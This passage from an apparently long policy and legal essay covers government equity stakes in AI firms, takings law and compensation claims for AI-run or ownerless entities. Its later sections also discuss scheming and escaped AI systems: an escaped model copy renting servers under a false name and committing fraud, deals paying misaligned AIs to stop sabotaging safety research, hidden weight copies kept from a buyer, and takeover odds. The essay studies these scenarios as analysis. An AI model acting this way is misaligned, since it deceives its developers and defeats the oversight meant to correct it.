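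A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the Treasury's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The directors they chose could put workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

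With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Many small shareholders never vote, though, so the commission would usually win.

### How many new shares make half

In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the plan as a 50 per cent tax on the companies' stock, a description that is easy to misread. New shares equal to half of the existing ones would give the state only a third of the company. To own half, the state needs as many new shares as there are existing ones. To own a fraction *s* of the company, it needs *s* / (1 − *s*) new shares for every existing share.

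Suppose a company is worth $200 million and has 100 million shares, so each is worth $2. For the table, suppose also that the tax does not change the company's total value.

| New shares given to the state | State's share of the company | Value of each share | Value left to the original owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | One-third | $1.33 | $133 million |
| 100 million | Half | $1.00 | $100 million |
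| 150 million | 60 per cent | $0.80 | $80 million |

The last row matches the bill's penalty for a company that underpays. That penalty would leave the state with a 60 per cent majority.

Under the bill, this tax would recur whenever a company issued more shares, even to its own staff, although Sanders called it a one-time tax. The Treasury would receive one free share for every share issued to anyone else. If the company in the second row wanted to raise $20 million for a data centre, it could sell 20 million shares at $1 each without the recurring tax. With the tax, it would have to sell about 22 million shares at 90 cents and give the Treasury the same number. The Treasury's holding would gain $10 million in value and the original owners would lose $10 million. The state would in effect collect half of whatever the company raised by selling shares, so the company would have a strong reason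 to borrow instead.

### Whether it is a tax or a taking

Ilya Somin, a law professor, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders' plan is a taking. Shares are private property, and taking half of a business requires compensation just as taking all of it does. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a small cable box on a roof. Somin thinks calling the plan a tax doesn't change this, because otherwise the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. He accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear, but thinks this plan is clearly a taking because Sanders wanted control as well as money.

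Somin wrote before the bill's text was published, but the text supports his argument. It would let the commission's directors act against the other shareholders' financial interests, an unusual power for a tax to confer. The bill's design is also odd for a measure meant to raise money. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but no payment could require the fund to sell shares. If the companies paid dividends of 1 per cent, a $1 trillion fund would receive $10 billion a year, less than the $50 billion that Congress could otherwise spend.

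The case for calling it a tax starts with the fact that every tax takes private property without compensation. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), the Supreme Court said that the Fifth Amendment does not limit Congress's power to tax unless a tax is so arbitrary that it is really confiscation. In 1934 the Court upheld a state tax on margarine even though the seller said the tax would destroy its business. A high rate alone therefore does not turn a tax into a taking.

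The bill calls its levy an excise, a tax on an activity. If it were a direct tax on property, the Constitution would require Congress to divide it among the states by population, which would be impractical. In 1911 the Court ruled that a tax on doing business as a corporation was an excise, and Sanders's supporters could argue that a tax on doing business in AI is one too.

But the companies in those cases owed money. The raisin growers in *Horne* had to hand over part of their crop, and the Court treated that as an appropriation, although nobody in that case had called it a tax. Congress could improve its position by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in cash or shares. But few companies could raise half their value in cash, so judges might not regard this as a real choice. As the bill stands, Somin probably has the better argument.

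Shareholders might still find it hard to sue, because they would own as many shares as before. In the AIG case, the Federal Circuit held that a claim over newly issued shares belonged to the company. But the company would have lost no cash or equipment, and the state would by then hold half the votes.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

### Intel's 433 million shares

President Donald Trump's administration has acquired shares by negotiation, and one of its first deals was with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, the government acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion, and became its largest shareholder. It paid about $20.50 a share, about a sixth less than the closing price of $24.80 on the day of the announcement.

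The real discount may have been larger, because Intel already expected much of the money. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* puts Intel's outstanding grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, at $5.7 billion. Intel would have received these grants in stages as it met performance targets. The other $3.2 billion came from an earlier award for making secure chips for the military. If Intel was certain to earn all of this, it gave up shares worth $10.7 billion only to get the money sooner and with fewer conditions, but if it was going to miss its targets, the government paid close to a normal price.

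The stake gave the government little control. The LPE Project explains that the agreement requires the government to vote for management's proposals and board candidates, with a few exceptions, and against all others.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent since the government's deal, during a broad rally in chip companies. The government's stake was then worth roughly $50 billion. A court asked to compensate Intel would probably ignore this gain, because it would value the shares on the day the government acquired them.

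Other deals followed quickly. In June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted about 20 companies in which the government had a stake, and by November Klaassen put the number at 40. The companies include producers of critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy.

### Consent under pressure

A company that agrees to hand over shares cannot normally claim that the government took them. It would have to show that officials forced it to agree or had no legal power to make the deal.

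Trump had put Intel under pressure by publicly calling for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. By Trump's account, quoted in RealClearMarkets' *How the Federal Government Turned Intel Into a Puppet* (2026), Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. The Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* describes similar pressure on other companies. For example, officials threatened to block a foreign takeover of U.S. Steel before the government obtained a stake in the company.

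A company can sometimes refuse a federal demand for control. *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* (DeHaven, 2026) describes how Pure Lithium did so. DeHaven notes that refusing is harder for a company that needs a federal permit or is waiting for promised federal money. An AI developer could be in that position if it needed approval to release a model, as it would under the MONITOR Act.

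The government's legal authority is also doubtful. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, Congress has let only a handful of agencies buy shares, including the Small Business Administration and a body that finances overseas development. The administration relies on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and various supply chain laws for its other deals. A complaint against the Intel deal, quoted in RealClearMarkets, contends that no law lets the government acquire stock in any publicly held company. The legal affairs site Lawfare says the administration has never publicly explained its authority for the Defense Department's investments.

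In the government's defence, the CHIPS Act lets officials attach conditions to funding and does not forbid them to ask for shares in return. That argument is weaker when they change the conditions after promising the money, as they did with Intel. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) finds no clear legal basis for the stakes and describes a bill sponsored by Republican Representative Warren Davidson that would provide one.

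If no law authorised a deal, the company could claim an illegal exaction, as AIG's shareholders did. But directors who have just made a deal to avoid conflict with the government have little reason to sue it, so a negotiated deal is harder to challenge than a compulsory tax. Somin also has legal objections to Trump's approach, but considers it less obviously unconstitutional than Sanders's.

### OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent

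On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Four weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Under the proposal, other leading American AI companies would also put 5 per cent of their shares into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend (GMA Network, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*). The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate its shares, so the government would pay nothing.

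The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* uses an $852 billion valuation of OpenAI, which would make the gift worth $42.6 billion. The other shareholders would gain only if the gift raised the company's value by more than 5.3 per cent, or about $45 billion. That is possible if the alternative is a hostile regulator. In late June OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals.

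These restrictions do not explain why OpenAI made the offer, because the talks had reportedly begun more than a year earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he wants the public to share in the profits from AI. Investors who spoke to Axios suspected the offer was a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration.

Public ownership would create a conflict of interest, because a government that delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of its own shares. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $500 million. With the 50 per cent stake in Sanders's bill, it would lose $5 billion, although the commission's duty to promote public safety might offset the incentive to avoid delays. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would bring companies and the state too close together.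 An analyst quoted by GMA Network expected other countries to demand their own stakes before letting American AI companies into their markets.

Neither side had announced a deal on the proposed 5 per cent stake by early December. Axios described the talks as very preliminary and thought a deal would probably need an Act of Congress, since the CHIPS Act could not provide the legal basis as it had for Intel. Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest in government stakes, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. The 5 per cent stake was still only a proposal in November, when *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compared ways for the government to own parts of AI companies.

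### Seizing only the controlling shares

A government that cares more about control than profit may need only a majority of the shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, like the one in the table above. Seizing all of them would cost $200 million, while seizing 51 per cent would cost $102 million and still let the government hire and fire the directors.

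Control can cost even less if a company separates voting rights from rights to profits. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's stock but has 61 per cent of the votes. A non-profit owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints its entire board.

Porcaro explains that Anthropic's flotation documents describe a single Class T share, which gives the trust that holds it the right to appoint a majority of the directors. A single Class F share, held by a company for the founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. A government that seized both would control the company but leave almost all of its economic value with the other shareholders.

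Porcaro doubts that a court would let the government take the two shares without paying, since control of Anthropic is clearly worth something. But the price might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to go public.

Takeover premiums are one rough guide to the value of control. In Britain in early 1977, takeover buyers paid an average of 34 per cent above the market price. That premium would be $68 million for the $200 million company, a third less than the cost of buying 51 per cent, and $476 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. This is probably too high for Anthropic's two shares, because a buyer in a takeover gets the profits as well as the votes. Alphabet's non-voting shares suggest a much lower value, since they trade at only a slight discount to its ordinary voting shares. That may be too low, because holders of the ordinary shares cannot outvote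 the founders, whose shares carry ten votes each.

A court would also have to decide what the holders of the two shares had lost. The trust receives no income from its share. If it also could not legally sell the share, the government could argue that the trust had lost nothing with a market price, however useful the share was to the state.

### What the other shareholders could claim

Anthropic's other shareholders would keep their shares, but the shares might be worth less under government control. If shares in the $200 million company fell from $2 to $1.20, the owners would lose $80 million. If the government had to cover this loss as well as the $68 million for control, it would pay $148 million, and it would have done better to buy the 51 per cent.

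The government probably would not have to compensate the other shareholders if taking one owner's shares reduced the value of theirs. When it takes part of someone's land, it normally pays for any damage to the rest, but here the damaged shares would belong to other people. Those shareholders would have to argue that their loss amounted to a regulatory taking, and a loss of 40 per cent is less than courts have usually required.

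The government could add that Anthropic's investors knew the risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and it warns in its flotation documents that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. The shareholders' best reply is that accepting trustees who would serve the company's mission did not mean accepting officials who might use the company for other purposes.

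If the government shut the company down, the other shareholders would lose almost everything, and Porcaro accepts that they would have an easier case. The discount is therefore more useful to a government that wants to run an AI company than to one that wants to dismantle it.

Engineers might also leave, so the government could end up controlling a much weaker company. A president who acted without Congress would face the same objection Truman faced over the steel mills. Porcaro expects judges to be sceptical of such a novel seizure and thinks it is unlikely to happen soon.

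Sanders's bill would give the Treasury half of every class of shares, so Anthropic would apparently have to issue a second Class T share and a second Class F share. The trust and the Treasury would then have an equal say in choosing most of the board.

### Waiting for the price to fall

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest nationalising the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. But many people rely on the products, so Schneier and Sanders want the government to keep them going. It would run the research as a national laboratory and the data centres as public utilities.

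In August, the shares of Nvidia and SpaceX had recently fallen. Investors have not rejected Anthropic since then. It went public on 19 November, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press.

Schneier and Sanders do not suggest a price, but they oppose a "golden parachute" for executives or investors. If the shares had already collapsed, the government could buy them cheaply at the market price, without a special rule. It might owe shareholders nothing if the company could survive only on public money, as in the cases of AIG and Northern Rock.

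A company's assets can still be expensive when its shares are cheap. Suppose a failed AI company owns chips and data centres worth $50 billion and owes its lenders $80 billion. Its shares are worthless, but the lenders are entitled to the $50 billion, so a government that wanted the data centres would have to pay the lenders or take over some of the debt. The research staff and the models might cost much less, but Schneier and Sanders would put the staff on civil service pay and accept that some would leave. The government could not use Senator Sanders's fund for any of this, because his bill forbids spending the fund's money to rescue a failing company.

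## Who could claim payment for an AI-run entity

Compensation goes to whoever owned the property the government took. That is easy to work out when people own the business, even if AI systems run it. It is harder when the business has no owners, or when an AI system controls money without belonging to any company.

### Companies that people own

In *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki (2018) reported a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can legally put an algorithm in control of a corporation. Delaware requires human directors for a corporation but not human managers for a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form of business whose owners are called members.

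Putting software in charge of a company does not change who owns it. Suppose an AI-run freight company has assets worth $100 million and owes $30 million. If the government takes all the assets, the company receives the $100 million award, its lenders get $30 million and its shareholders keep the remaining $70 million. If the government takes the shares instead, the shareholders claim payment directly and the debts stay with the company.

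The AI system gets nothing in either case, but it could affect the claim, because a company's managers normally decide whether the company sues. An AI manager might refuse to sue, as AIG's board did, or settle for too little. The shareholders would then have to replace the AI manager or persuade a court to let them sue on the company's behalf.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", which people would own but AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its main purpose is to give the law an identifiable body to hold responsible when millions of AI systems are doing business. It would also make clear who could claim compensation, since every A-corp would have human owners.

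### A company with no owners

The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way to create a company that nobody owns. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account. An LLC with no members could give such software a legal form. The construction has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
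2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC internally, under which the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program to the LLC, along with any money and equipment it needs.
4. The person resigns, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC is still a legal person, so it can own lorries and sign contracts, and the program decides which ones. Bayern (2016) argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that this works because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm, so the program does not have to be intelligent.

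The last step, leaving the LLC without members, is the weakest. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and Bayern's claim depends on whether the operating agreement can override such a rule. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, describes the claim as limited to certain American states. Courts might also refuse to accept the result because it is unfamiliar or because judges fear what AI systems would do with it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects these objections, but they remain hard to dismiss until a court has ruled on such a company.

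In a shorter article, Bayern (2019) offers a fallback by asking whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. The two differ little in who controls the company but greatly in who gets paid, because the powerless members would still own the business and could claim its value if the government took it.

If an LLC with no members is valid, it could probably sue for a taking, because the Fifth Amendment protects companies' property as well as people's. It would need a lawyer, since federal courts do not let companies represent themselves, but the program running it could hire one. Any award would belong to the LLC, so the program would also control the money.

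The government's best defence would be that the LLC had already dissolved for lack of members. Someone would then have to sell the assets and pay the creditors, which in the freight example would leave $70 million. The founder might be entitled to that money, because under the uniform LLC law that many states have adopted, a member who resigns normally keeps the right to a share of whatever the company pays out. If the founder had given up that right too, the money would have no owner and would probably go to the state. An ownerless entity could therefore be the cheapest kind to dismantle, if the court agreed that it had dissolved.

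The government would first have to discover that the entity had no owners. In the longer article, also called *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warns that an algorithm can hide its nature behind a company while trading and building up wealth. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled businesses. Moving to another state might help an entity survive, since American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

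### An AI system with no legal status

Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that an AI system cannot make an enforceable contract and that its owner can take anything it earns. An AI system outside any company could control money but not own it, so it could not claim compensation.

Most of what an escaped AI controlled would still belong to somebody. Suppose a copy of the freight company's model escapes, rents servers under a false name and makes $2 million, partly by selling bookkeeping services and partly by fraud. The servers belong to the firm that rents them out, and the weights belong to the model's developer. Fraud victims can claim their money back. The honest earnings are harder to assign. The developer could argue that its own property earned them, but that argument might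 also make it responsible for the fraud. If nobody proved a better right to the money, the state could treat it as unclaimed.

If the $2 million is in a cryptocurrency account and only the AI system has the key, a court can decide who owns the money but cannot hand it over.

### State bans on AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to have legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to pay damages. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), four states had denied it to AI systems by September 2026, and legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to do so since 2022.

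| Law or bill | Status | What it provides | Effect on compensation claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee | Enacted in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | AI systems cannot be legal persons | An AI system cannot claim in its own name, but a company that it runs still can |
| Washington, South Carolina and Missouri | Bills | The same definitions as Utah's law | The same |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 and Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Bills | AI systems are not sentient and cannot be persons, own property or hold corporate office | Claims belong to people or companies, and it becomes doubtful whether an AI system may manage a company |
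| Wisconsin's AB 959 | Did not pass | AI systems could have had no legal rights or responsibilities | An AI system could not have claimed |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces the wording in the second row to Utah. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records the newest of the four laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* will lapse unless legislators pass it by the end of December, when the 2025–26 session ends.

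The four laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons, and they leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. They probably would not block Bayern's LLC, since the legal person is the company, not the program. The Ohio and Missouri bills might, because they would bar AI systems from corporate office. But a company formed elsewhere could argue that its home state's law decides who may manage it.

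A state ban would probably also block a claim under the US Constitution. Federal courts usually look to state law to decide what property a person has, and under such a ban an AI system has none. A legislature that passes a ban before AI systems own anything takes no property from them. If it first granted them property rights and later repealed those rights, it might have to pay for what they had acquired, unless it had reserved the power to repeal.

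### If AI systems could own property

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue from human safety, so they do not need to show that the systems are conscious. In their model, people and a capable AI system with different goals each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get less than if neither had.

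A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. Each deal in the model earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 deals each has more than it would have gained from a surprise attack. The AI system also needs property rights, since otherwise somebody could confiscate its earnings.

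Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed to make cooperation the better choice. But discounting can also mean that no number of deals is enough. An endless series of 3-point deals has a present value of 5,000 points at an interest rate of 0.06 per cent per deal, and less at any higher rate. The risk of confiscation has much the same effect as interest. If each deal carried a 0.1 per cent chance that the government would take everything and end the trade, the series would be worth about 3,000 points, and attacking would look better. On this reasoning, a reliable promise of compensation would strengthen the AI system's reason to cooperate.

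With these rights, an AI system could claim compensation like any other owner if the government took its money or computers. Claims over its weights would be harder to settle. The developer currently owns them, so a law that freed the system from its developer might be a taking, and the developer would be the first to claim. If the system then owned its weights and the government deleted them, the claimant would be destroyed along with the property, and somebody else would have to collect the money. A court would also struggle to find a market price for the weights, because the system could not sell them without selling itself.

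Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law recognise an AI system's property only while the system avoids using its wealth to become more dangerous, for example by buying weapons or improving itself without human supervision. They would base penalties on how much a breach helped the system gain power, even if no harm had resulted yet. A government that confiscated property under such a rule would owe no compensation, because the confiscation would be a penalty.

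They also expect people to override AI rights after something like a failed takeover, and find this less morally troubling than overriding human rights. That makes the proposal safer for people but weakens the incentive it relies on, because an AI system would value its property less if it expected to lose it in a crisis.

### Influence that nobody granted

The British South Africa Company's charter allowed the Crown to end the company's rule after twenty-five years. An AI-run freight business that grew by buying lorries, renting warehouses and signing contracts would have no such charter. Hospitals might depend on its deliveries, and towns might fear losing its depots, but no legislature gave it that influence or could recall it. To end that influence, the government would have to buy the assets, prove that the business broke the law, or ban the activity and face any takings claim.

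A city that hired an AI-run entity to run its port or decide benefit claims would be delegating public work, and it could set the terms for taking that work back. The contract could fix an end date, set a price for the equipment, and require the entity to hand over its records. The city would find it much harder to get those terms once the port could not operate without the entity.

### Whether an AI system would accept payment

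Stockholders accepted buyouts because most of them wanted an income and did not mind where it came from. Buyouts would probably work just as well with the human owners of an AI-run business. But if the business has no owners, or its AI system could obstruct the closure, the government might have to offer something to the system itself.

The proposals published in 2025 and 2026 concern a narrower kind of deal, in which someone, usually an AI developer, pays an AI system to reveal that it has been pursuing goals of its own, or to stop sabotaging safety research. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests donating money to a foundation whose trustees would look after the system's interests. The system could spend part of the money once the developer had checked some of its work, provided the spending did no harm. The rest would stay invested until people had better tools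 for judging whether the system had kept to the deal.

An AI system might accept such an offer if it had little hope of getting more by force. Redwood Research has in mind systems with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Stronger systems would probably ignore the offer, and *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, by Redwood Research analyst Lukas Finnveden, shows how much it could take to persuade them. Suppose people offer an AI system half of all future resources, there is a 50 per cent chance that they will keep the promise, and the system halves the value again because it cannot be sure that the evidence it sees is real. The offer is then worth only 12.5 per cent of all future resources. That might deter a system with a 10 per cent chance of seizing everything, but not one with a 20 per cent chance.

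It is also unclear whether AI systems want money. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave Claude 3 Opus, an older model, a chance to object to tasks it disliked, and in some versions added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money had no more effect on its behaviour than offering a chance to raise its objections with Fish. Giving up one task is also a much smaller concession than giving up a business.

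An AI system has good reasons to doubt a promise of payment. Its developer can wipe its memory or show it false evidence. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that even if the AI received the login details of a real bank account, it should worry that somebody would take the money back before it could spend it. People defend each other's property partly because they could be the next to lose theirs, and they may not see the same risk to themselves when someone takes an AI system's property.

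One option is for people who can already go to court to claim the payment. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme in which the developer signs contracts with chosen individuals, who can sue if it does not pay and whom the AI system trusts to use the money as agreed. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* offers rules that a developer could adopt to give its systems more reason to believe it. A government, unlike a private developer, could add a statute and a budget, but a later legislature might repeal the statute.

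The state bans on AI personhood would not necessarily prevent these arrangements, because a foundation or a human representative would hold the money. Finnveden also considers a developer that promises 10 per cent of its shares for payments to AI systems. If the government later nationalised the company, the AI systems could not claim compensation themselves, but a foundation that held the shares could, like any other shareholder. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the foundation could claim $100 billion for the AI systems' benefit.

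### What the money would buy

The stockholders of a chartered company could spend their buyout money however they liked and still not regain the company's powers, partly because there were so many of them. In an LLC with no members, the program running the business would keep the whole payment and decide how to use it.

An AI program that received the payment could use it to start again. Suppose the government pays $100 million to close an ownerless freight business, and the money goes to the program that ran it. If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, the program could run about 3,800 chips for a year. It could also set up another company or hire lobbyists to oppose the next closure. The Hudson's Bay Company also stayed in business after its surrender, but it had given up its powers of government, whereas the freight program's influence came from trading.

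*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely an AI system could spend them and how much long-term influence they would give it. Almost any system with long-term goals would want money it can spend on anything, but that kind of payment is also the most likely to help it seize power. Computing time for a harmless project is safer but may be worth much less to the system. A government could therefore pay less for the same concession by letting the system spend the payment more freely, but at greater risk.

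A yearly payment would be safer than a lump sum, because the government could stop it if the AI system returned to business. It would resemble the East India Company's guaranteed dividend, except that the stockholders' dividend did not depend on their conduct. The risk of losing the payment would discourage the system from starting again, but it would also make the offer less believable, since officials could save money by falsely claiming a breach.

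Officials would have trouble proving a real breach too. A buyer of an ordinary business can make the seller promise not to compete, and can usually find out if the seller breaks that promise. But an AI system could hand over the weights it was known to have and keep a hidden copy. That copy might not keep to the deal. Transformer notes that nobody knows whether a deal with one instance of a model would commit the others.

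Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to end. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI system has been plotting. The system could plot more and sell the evidence. If governments became known for buying out ownerless businesses, an AI system could likewise build one to sell. Limiting payment to entities formed before a certain date would remove that incentive, as long as AI systems believed the government would stick to the limit.
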